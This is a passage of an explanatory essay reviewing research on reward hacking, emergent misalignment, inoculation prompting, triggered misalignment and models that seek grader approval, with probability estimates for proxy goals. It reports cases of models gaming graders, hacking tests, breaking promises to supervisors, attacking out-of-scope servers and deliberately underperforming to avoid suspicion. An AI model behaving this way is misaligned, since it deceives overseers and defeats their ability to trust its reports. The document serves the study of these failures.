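Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the mouse's mazes for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 short maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used them to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The right answer could be any of the four options in one version of the training and was always option A in the other. The rewards were accurate in both versions, but in the second a model could also earn them by choosing A without doing any maths.

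The test used 135 new problems with the options shuffled. After the shuffled training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got about 67 percent right and chose A 33 percent of the time. After the biased training, it got 26 percent right, about what guessing would give, and chose A 99 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B ended at 31 percent correct and chose A 94 percent of the time. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and showed little preference for A.

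Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. In one problem, a Qwen model with three billion parameters correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which was $3. According to a judge model, this Qwen model reached the right answer in its reasoning but selected a wrong option in 66 percent of test problems, compared with 6 percent after unbiased training. A stricter check, which used only the last number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19 percent. Pretraining had given the model the ability that the designers wanted it to use, but reinforcement still trained it to choose by position.

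Mishra and colleagues describe the two strategies as earning identical reward, but that holds only for a model that never makes mistakes. In the biased training, choosing A is always right, while solving the problems is right only as often as the model can solve them. A model that solves 67 percent of the problems gains 33 percentage points by switching to A, and one that solves 95 percent gains only 5. This may partly explain why the larger Qwen models resisted. The experiment therefore measures how much extra reward the proxy earned as well as how easy it was to learn.

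The order of training probably also favored the proxy. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the next they gave the letter before their reasoning. They could reason before answering only in the last stage, after choosing A had been rewarded for two stages. Brown and Young saw early preferences persist similarly in their maze agents.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from a general-knowledge test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 72 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the random seed, compared with 24 to 32 percent after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues then asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 trials when killing was option A, but never when the two options were swapped. This suggests that the model was still favoring option A, not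 that maths training had given it a murderous character.

Further reinforcement with shuffled answers only partly removed the habit. After 200 more steps, some models had recovered on the maths problems, but the small Qwen model still chose killing 70 percent of the time when it was option A.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model in ways that involve much richer concepts than the position of an answer. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, without any warning that it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment and published a further account in *Nature* in 2026.

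Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, so the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving users unrequested insecure code, as in the original data, makes sense only if the assistant has bad intentions, whereas a teacher's request provides an innocent reason for it.

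How often the broad misbehaviour appears depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions the original team had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but 6 percent on 48 questions it had preregistered. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 240 new prompts. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned with both random seeds than a copy trained on secure code.

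The effect doesn't strictly require a large model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with half a billion parameters, trained on other harmful datasets. The paper also reports the effect with only a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the network's weights. Perhaps insecure code is a weak hint of bad character that only large models pick up.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during the 40 steps of training. On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill before any broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that showed broad misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

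### General and narrow solutions

A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else. None of the training examples concerns Nazis or medicine, so in the earlier notation the share of distinguishing situations is zero. Inductive bias or chance therefore determines whether the model learns the narrow solution or the general one.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow misalignment directly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this work found that the two correspond to different directions in the network's internal activity, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports Soligo, Turner and colleagues' explanation, which is that the broad solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions about pretraining text. This is the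 most direct measurement so far of an inductive bias that favours one generalisation over another in a language model. However, it concerns supervised fine-tuning, and it compares two kinds of misbehaviour rather than a proxy goal and an intended one.

A general solution can need a smaller change to the weights than a narrow one. Suppose the logit for harmful advice is the sum of two terms, a general weight multiplied by 3 on every question and a medical weight multiplied by 1 on medical questions only. All the training questions are medical. To reach a logit of 5, the model can set the general weight to 5/3 or the medical weight to 5, which is three times as large. Gradient descent from zero would change both, and the general weight would supply nine tenths of the logit, as the corner did in the mouse example. The model would then give harmful advice on other subjects 99 percent of the time.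 The multipliers are invented, but pretraining could plausibly make a broad concept like "harmful" stronger than "harmful, but only about medicine".

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find solutions that fitted the narrow data equally well without broad misalignment, but found no strong examples. They did find that they could use the models' internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This supports the idea that the starting model largely determines how narrow training generalizes.

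Broad misalignment appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, which seems to count against this account, because we would expect the network to learn an easier solution first. But the two findings may be compatible. The narrow and general solutions both produce insecure code, so early progress on the coding task doesn't show which one the network is learning, and a weak general tendency might not show up in answers about other subjects until it grows stronger. Or the model may learn a fairly narrow rule first and drift toward the general one later, when little is left to learn about the code.

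### Is the general solution a character?

Many researchers think that the model takes on a character, or persona, that it learned in pretraining. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found a direction in its internal activity that mediated the broad misbehaviour. Adding the direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the first one made 2.83 percent of its answers misaligned. The effect is small, but it suggests that pretraining had already built some of the mechanism behind the misbehaviour. Whether fine-tuning used the direction depended on the training method.

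Fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned even when the data contain nothing harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training it to express popular tastes had no such effect. It's hard to see any link between unpopular tastes and malice except that the same sort of character might have both.

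A single evil persona can't explain every case, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested, and cites evidence that insecure code leads to controlling and privacy-violating behaviour while incorrect advice leads to directly harmful recommendations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, yet the share of misaligned answers in a related test on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent. The models seem to have carried a good habit into a setting where it was wrong,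 which doesn't require an evil persona.

This evidence supports the general form of the compression argument. Pretrained models seem to learn one broad change more easily than a narrow one, even when the narrow one would fit the data. The direction of that change depends on which broad concept the examples suggest. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, thinks that narrow good training may produce an equally broad "emergent alignment", according to a write-up by Qureshi. If so, accurate rewards could help the intended goal spread well beyond the training tasks, but the effects of a few bad rewards could spread too.

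### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing what the designers wanted. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues studied its side effects by using supervised fine-tuning to train models on a dataset called School of Reward Hacks. Each task description includes an easily exploited scoring method, such as counting phrases like "grateful" in a thank-you note, and the example answer exploits it. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this training produced emergent misalignment without harmful content in the data, although the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models.

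In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with reinforcement. Their models learned to hack in a realistic training pipeline and then misbehaved in other ways. The developers added safety training that used reinforcement from human feedback on ordinary chat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment then disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

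At least three explanations could fit a result like this. The model might have acquired a proxy goal, such as making tests pass. It might be pursuing reward and have learned that graders make mistakes. Or it might have taken on the character of a cheat, who lies even when there is nothing to gain. Misbehaviour outside scored tasks fits the third explanation best, because a model whose only goal is to make tests pass has no reason to lie in an unrelated conversation. A reward-seeking model might have a reason, though, if it treats that conversation as graded too.

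These cases show how well a goal the model already has survives training that rewards the wrong behaviour. Because the reward favoured that behaviour, they aren't evidence that inductive bias favours a proxy over an equally rewarded goal. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They taught the model these rules through synthetic documents, supervised examples and reinforcement, then used reinforcement to reward breaking them.

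One experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised answers to the plain versions. The original gpt-oss-20b's rate of seriously harmful answers to new maths-style requests rose from 8 to 82 percent within 60 steps. Models with the constitution reached 60 percent in that time and roughly matched the original model by step 120. A constitution without the rule against harm delayed the change about as much, so the delay didn't come from valuing harmlessness in particular.

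In the other experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with exploitable scoring and tested them on tasks that only a hack could pass. The original model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on one such benchmark. The models with the constitution also learned to hack there, but they still hacked less than the original on tasks like the thank-you note. So the character persisted on tasks that the new rewards didn't cover.

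The models with the constitution preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers with reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34 percent of its harmful answers. So a model that still states its principles may not be acting on them.

A capable starting model can also make the problem worse. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted small safety-related grid worlds into text and trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. The models saw one reward, while a hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. Reinforcement widened the gap between the reward and the hidden score. The models were good enough to find a high-reward strategy quickly, so they settled on it before they tried a safer one. More detailed credit assignment, prompts to explore and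 an entropy bonus didn't solve this.

### Changing the instruction changes the lesson

The results on inoculation prompting are the best evidence that a model's tendency to learn the wrong thing can be changed. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversations. They then trained it on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capital letters instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

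The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. When the training examples begin with an instruction describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the model still learns to write insecure code, but its broad misbehaviour at test time falls sharply. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. In fine-tuning, the push on the training answer's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. If an answer has a probability of 1 percent without the instruction and 90 percent with it, the instruction cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.10, or to about a tenth of its strength. The instruction already produces most of the behaviour, so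 the weights need to change less.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), includes a case much closer to the mouse and the corner. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. When tested on reviews with the opposite pattern, the ordinarily fine-tuned model relied on ambiance and lost accuracy. When the training prompts told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance, it relied on ambiance much less at test time and regained most of the lost accuracy.

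The training answers were identical in both runs, so the data don't determine which rule the model learns. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence the bias, but they have to know which proxy to name. Instructions about a different concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. The method can also be sensitive to wording. In another task, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made the instruction far less effective.

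### Misalignment behind a trigger

A model can also learn the unwanted behaviour but restrict it to prompts that resemble its training data. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that this may mislead researchers who remove a cue between training and testing. A model that misbehaves rarely without the cue may still misbehave when the cue is present.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such dormant habits after supervised fine-tuning on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 25 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate under the same instruction was still 22.3 percent.

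In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Its answers to someone bored on a road trip were fine, but when the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

This differs from CoinRun, where moving a small share of the coins made the agent pursue coins almost everywhere. Following the proxy lost reward in the new CoinRun levels. Here, the harmless conversations penalise misbehaviour in general, but the insecure code still supports it in coding contexts, so a model can fit both kinds of data by misbehaving only in those contexts. Mixed data may not be necessary, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* found that triggers alone could confine the misbehaviour when every training example was harmful.

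Inoculation instructions can themselves become triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads it to identify as Hitler when a prompt uses a particular format. Adding an instruction about adopting an unexpected character during training mostly suppressed this behavior, but including the same instruction at test time brought it back in nearly every answer. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back some of the time.

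The problem is smaller when training resembles reinforcement more closely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies under an inoculation prompt. Repeating the prompt at test time led to 21.6 percent misaligned answers when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. The researchers suggest that these differences may help explain why MacDiarmid's team, which used reinforcement, found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Neither team ran the same trigger tests after full reinforcement, so the size of the remaining problem is uncertain.

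### Reinforcement stays close to the starting model

The most hopeful evidence about reinforcement comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compares models taught new tasks by reinforcement with models taught by supervised fine-tuning. A language model learned maths, science questions and tool use, and a simulated robot learned to pick up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement had lost much less of their earlier ability.

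They explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a low KL divergence from the starting model. It learns from answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would almost never have given.

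For a reward of 1 or 0, the closest policy that always succeeds has a simple form. It drops the unsuccessful answers and keeps the others in their original proportions:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in R}\pi_0(y'\mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \in R$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $x$ is the task and $R$ is the set of answers that earn the reward. Suppose the starting model solves a coding task honestly in 30 percent of attempts, exploits the tests in 2 percent and fails in the rest. The closest policy that always earns the reward solves the task honestly 94 percent of the time. If the task is harder, and the starting model solves it honestly in only 0.5 percent of attempts but still exploits the tests in 2 percent, the closest such policy exploits the tests 80 percent of the time. Staying close to a well-behaved model therefore protects the intended behaviour only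 where that behaviour already succeeds fairly often.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a small network that had to label images of digits as odd or even. Any even digit was a correct label for an even number, so many policies were correct. The trained network's divergence from the starting network predicted forgetting very well ($R^2=0.96$), whichever training method they used. In language models the relationship was weaker but substantial ($R^2=0.71$). When they used supervised fine-tuning to train the small network on the labels closest to what it already produced, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the new behaviour is from the old, and reinforcement happens to keep that distance small.

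This is an inductive bias toward whatever the model was already doing. If pretraining and earlier fine-tuning have made the model mostly helpful and honest, the bias favours the intended goal. But it doesn't favour either of two policies that give the same answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measure divergence on that task, so both policies have the same divergence even if they would behave quite differently elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues' models also learned by reinforcement, and they still chose A on questions about other subjects.

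Some evidence suggests that reward hacking requires a larger change to a model than clean learning does. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that weight updates changed direction much more in runs where a model learned to hack maths tasks than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. Designers would need a clean run to use this method.

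### Following the grader

After enough reinforcement, a model's beliefs about its grader may start to influence its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement run for capabilities, without safety training. They couldn't detect reward-seeking just by watching the model do its tasks, because a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

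Instead, they changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of it, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then put each copy in a coding environment where it could finish the task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

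| Point in the reinforcement run | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar though less uniform trend over 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. Its behaviour changed little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so it hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. They also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to hack rewards. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified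 model.

This is evidence, though not decisive, against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement won't spontaneously produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whatever its reasons. A model that pursues a high score for its own sake counts, and so does one that pursues it to avoid retraining. They also stress that a model may seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

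The result fits the suggestion that a single broad goal can replace many narrow proxies. Working out what the grader will reward is a useful strategy in almost every environment, and a pretrained model already has the concept of a grader. More varied training may not remove this strategy. A policy that correctly predicts the grader gets full reward in every training situation, however many the designers add, so the reward can't distinguish it from a policy that pursues the intended goal.

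Outside these experiments, the evidence is harder to interpret. Khursheed and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026. OpenAI agents attacked servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope, and a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. Both could reflect a drive to finish the task, a belief that a grader would reward success, or a habit of reasoning around rules. Højmark and colleagues take a clearer case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows a concern with oversight, but not what the model was trying to achieve by avoiding suspicion.

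Written reasoning sometimes helps. The two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts from tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit such reasoning. It seems much rarer in ordinary use. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes confirmed rates of about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and 0.03 percent of replies in ChatGPT. Even explicit reasoning can be ambiguous. OpenAI describes a model that wanted to "pass", used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and referred to both an evaluation and a training environment.

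A model can appear to behave well for the wrong reasons. In the grid worlds, Çağatan and Zhao found that a large Qwen model got an excellent safety score on a test of whether agents resist interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. Højmark and colleagues saw a model side with users against the grader, reasoning that graders would reward it for choosing users.

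## How likely proxy goals are, and which tests would separate the views

Even if inductive biases favour the intended goal over any single proxy, training may be more likely to produce one of the proxies than the intended goal, because the probability also depends on how much reward each goal earns and how many proxies fit the training.

### Selection and prior

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) combine these considerations in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define a motivation as a pattern of computation that pushes a system toward actions it expects to lead to some outcome. In their model, two things determine how likely a motivation is to drive the system after training. The first is how much the motivation causes its own selection by producing behaviour that training reinforces. The second is an implicit prior, which covers everything else that makes training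 more likely to produce one motivation than another.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a model that grades its work. They draw a causal graph that runs from the agent's actions, through the tests and the score, to the reward, and then to the influence a motivation will have once the agent is deployed. To estimate how strongly training selects for a motivation, they find its target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target would increase the motivation's influence. An agent that only wants to pass correct tests does fairly well, but it would get more reward if it also passed the faulty tests and pleased the grading model.

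Whether training reinforces a proxy goal sometimes depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a coding agent wants the log files to show a high reward. If it can edit the logs, it will do that, and training won't reinforce the goal. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will reinforce the goal even though it has nothing to do with writing good code.

Selection for reward puts the intended goal at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed. But training usually stops before behaviour is optimal, so motivations that earn less reward can survive. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without some of the reward hacks that selection would favour, because the models never tried those hacks.

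The prior includes several considerations, which favour different motivations:

| Consideration | What it may favour |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Reward-seeking or scheming, because one general motivation covers every context |
| Speed | Bundles of context-specific habits, which need less reasoning |
| Pretraining | Whatever the model already tended to do |
| Salience | The intended goal, if a written specification keeps it prominent |

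Only salience clearly favours the intended goal, though pretraining may too. In this account, simplicity counts against bundles of narrow proxies, but most of the goals it favours instead are not ones the designers wanted.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the whole procedure to Bayesian updating. In odds form, for one proxy and the intended goal, it amounts to

$$\frac{P(\text{proxy})}{P(\text{intended})}=\frac{\text{prior}(\text{proxy})}{\text{prior}(\text{intended})}\times\frac{\text{selection}(\text{proxy})}{\text{selection}(\text{intended})}$$

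If both goals earn the same reward throughout training, the selection factor is 1 and the odds depend only on the prior. Elliott and colleagues studied a special case, an idealised learner. If the proxy is simpler by $\delta\lambda$ and loses an average of $\alpha\Delta$ per episode, the odds in its favour after $n$ episodes are roughly $n^{\delta\lambda}e^{-n\alpha\Delta}$ for this learner.

### What the model leaves out

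The most serious objection is that the model omits reflection. Oliver Habryka raised this in a comment, saying he expects reflection to be among the main influences on what powerful AI systems want. An agent with conflicting motivations may think about how to reconcile them and settle on something that training never favoured over the others. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, described such a process in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). In the scenario, an AI has competing drives, becomes capable enough to ask how they fit together, and makes goals such as acquiring power its highest aims.

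In a clarification from May 2026, Mallen accepted that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects culture to shape what AI systems want, as it has for people, once those systems share memories and work together for long periods. Both processes would act on the motivations that training produced, so it is still useful to know what those are. But the probability that an AI has a proxy goal at the end of training may be different a year later.

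Another limitation is path dependence, meaning that what a network learns depends on what it learned before. If training penalises an agent a few times for a crude reward hack, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't help much if training usually works like this. Brown and Young saw a mild case in their maze agents, which kept goals they had learned early in training.

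The basic model also assumes that developers deploy whatever training produces, but they normally test a system first and retrain it if they dislike the result. For example, they could credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system that seeks reward would accept, but one that seeks deployment would refuse to look safe. Such tests remove some unwanted motivations but may select for others that are harder to detect.

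Training could also change an agent's beliefs without changing its goal. Suppose an agent wants to do what its developers want, and loses reward for refusing to hard-code the expected answer to a faulty test. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training might make it believe the developers wanted the answer hard-coded, rather than make it care less about them. Convincing the agent that the developers don't want this would separate the two explanations, because only an agent with the mistaken belief would then stop hard-coding answers.

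### From odds to a probability

Suppose that $N$ proxies and one intended goal fit the training equally well, that each proxy is $k$ times less likely than the intended goal, and that the agent ends up with exactly one of these goals. The probability that it has a proxy goal is then

$$P(\text{some proxy})=\frac{N}{N+k}$$

If there are 50 possible proxy goals, each eight times less likely than the intended goal, the chance that training produces a proxy is 86 percent (odds of 50 to 8), even though the intended goal is the most likely single outcome. If each proxy is instead a million times less likely, the chance of getting any of the 50 is about one in 20,000.

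| How many times less likely each proxy is | 5 proxies | 50 proxies | 5,000 proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.5% |

If each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability, a goal three bits simpler than another is eight times as likely, and one 20 bits simpler is about a million times as likely. So the answer could change from "probably a proxy" to "almost certainly not" depending on whether the intended goal is three or 20 bits simpler than its rivals. Researchers can't currently measure a goal's complexity in a large network anywhere near that precisely.

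Splitting a proxy goal into more specific variants doesn't make it more likely. "Go to the top-right corner" could count as one goal, or as 40 if we distinguish between going to the exact corner, stopping one square short, approaching along the top wall and so on. If the corner goal as a whole is eight times less likely than the intended goal, its 40 variants share that probability. Treating each variant as only eight times less likely would overstate their total probability. It is safer to count two descriptions as the same goal if they lead to the same choices in the situations that matter, and to ask how much probability the proxies have in total. The counting-argument dispute depended on much the same issue.

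Selection can change the result quickly. If more varied training rules out 45 of the 50 proxies, the chance that the model learns a proxy falls from 86 to 38 percent. If a recurring grading error then makes one of the remaining five 100 times more likely, the chance rises to 93 percent. One systematic mistake in the reward can therefore outweigh even a fairly strong bias toward the intended goal.

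The formula also assumes that an agent has only one goal, which was not true of the mouse. For agents like the mouse, it makes more sense to ask how much of their behaviour a proxy explains.

### Published estimates

The estimates in Kokotajlo's forecast come from Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who were the full-time authors of *AI 2027*. In April 2025 each of them gave a probability that a kind of goal would "feature prominently" in a true account of how Agent-3, the scenario's automated research engineer, behaves:

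| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies or instrumentally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Total | 260% | 250% | 250% |

Each person's probabilities add up to about 250 percent because several kinds of goal can feature prominently in the same agent. This means each person expected about two and a half kinds to be prominent, on average. All three also thought it at least 80 percent likely that the agent would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Lifland's 50 percent for proxies is therefore compatible with 40 percent for the developers' intentions, and some of the imagined outcomes include both.

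The row for proxies is an imperfect estimate of how likely proxy goals are, because it includes instrumentally useful goals such as knowledge and resources and leaves out some proxies. For example, an agent that learned a convenient misreading of "always be honest" would have a proxy goal if the misreading didn't reduce its reward in training, but that goal would fall under the forecast's category for unintended versions of the specification.

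In the August 2026 interview, Lifland recalled giving "maybe 10% or 20%" to the scenario's outcome, in which the AI adopts instrumentally useful goals as its ultimate aims. This figure is lower because the outcome is much more specific, so it isn't evidence that Lifland had become less worried about proxies.

Lifland also said that the team arrived at the scenario's account of AI goals by listing hypotheses, discussing them at a whiteboard and choosing one that seemed plausible. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding have more evidence behind them, such as trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, updated those forecasts in August 2026 using further methods. Lifland told AXRP that good forecasting of AI goals is still lacking, so the percentages in the table are best read as informed guesses.

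Lifland sketched a better method. It would start from the goals that a specific training process could produce, give each a prior probability, and estimate how strongly training and later testing select between them. A simulation could then follow the AI's goals step by step. The method lacks a way to calculate how much each intervention changes the odds. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested setting inductive biases aside and tracking only the selection pressure. That could work if training includes many situations where the goals lead to different behavior, but if it includes none, there is no selection between the goals to track.

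### Swapping which goal is simpler

Another experiment in which a mouse runs to the corner wouldn't settle much, because both sides can explain that result by saying the corner was the simpler goal. A better test would change which goal is simpler while keeping the reward the same.

Suppose that during training an object is always in the same place, so an agent earns the same reward whether it seeks the object or the place. The designers intend it to seek the object. In one version of the experiment, the object is a plain yellow patch, and the place is hard to work out, such as the square diagonally opposite the agent's starting point. In the other, the agent can recognise the object only by an intricate pattern, and the place is always the top-right corner. After training, the experimenters move the object elsewhere to see which the agent seeks.

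If inductive biases favour intended goals as such, agents should seek the object in both versions. If the biases favour simpler goals, agents should seek the object in the first version and the corner in the second. If agents seek the place in both, some property of the place other than simplicity must matter, perhaps that it guides every step of the route.

The first result is hard to imagine in a network trained from scratch, because it has no information about what its designers intended. For such a network, the objection that biases work against proxies amounts to the claim that people tend to choose goals that are simple for networks. With a pretrained language model, designers can name the intended goal in the instructions. Repeating the swap with and without such an instruction would show whether naming the goal can outweigh the greater simplicity of a proxy.

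An undated research plan, the *Simplicity-Bias Research Project*, has a similar design for classifiers. It would give a network two features that predict the answer equally well but differ in complexity, then measure which one the network relies on. The plan distinguishes how hard a feature is to describe in the input from how hard it is for a network to learn to detect and use it. It would measure the first with tools from mathematical logic and the second with the local learning coefficient. So far, the project has run only a toy experiment on the simplest measures of a feature, such as how many entries of the input it involves and whether its position is fixed.

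Brown and Young's grid of colours and shapes contains something like a swap for agents, since whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the goal object while the reward stayed the same. But they inferred each feature's strength from what agents chose, so their data can't show whether the stronger features were simpler or just easier to see.

### Measuring complexity before testing

Explanations that appeal to simplicity can easily become circular, because whether a network learned the corner or the cheese, one can say afterwards that the goal it learned must have been simpler. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the complexity of both goals and write down a prediction before testing which goal the network learned.

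In 2022 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this kind in the Cold Takes appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*. The experimenters first show that a pretrained model can recognise red. They then choose a training procedure that should encourage it to use that ability, such as rewarding it whenever it approaches a red object. Before training, they predict that the model will learn a specific different goal, such as approaching purple objects, because that goal is more natural for gradient descent. A series of correct predictions in different domains would be strong evidence that proxy goals are common and that the people who expect them understand why. Someone who thinks inductive biases prevent proxy goals should expect the model to approach red objects nearly every time.

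A researcher could make such predictions by estimating the local learning coefficient. They could train one mouse to seek the corner and another, using scattered cheese, to seek the cheese. Both would have almost no regret in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. The researcher could estimate each mouse's coefficient in those mazes, where a lower coefficient means a simpler goal, and then train new mice in the same mazes to see which goal they learn. The objection implies that for ordinary tasks the intended goal will usually have the lower coefficient and networks will usually learn it, while the opposing view implies that the proxy will often have the lower coefficient.

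If the coefficients differ by 10, the theory predicts that after 10,000 episodes the idealised learner favours the simpler policy by $10{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{40}$, to one. Nearly every mouse should therefore learn the same goal. If roughly half the random seeds led to each goal, that would suggest that real training doesn't follow the idealised learner closely, unless the two goals are almost equally complex.

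Elliott and colleagues have estimated the coefficient during training, but they did not use it to predict which of two goals with equal reward a network would learn. Measurement error is also a problem, because their estimates for policies at the same stage differed by far more than 10.

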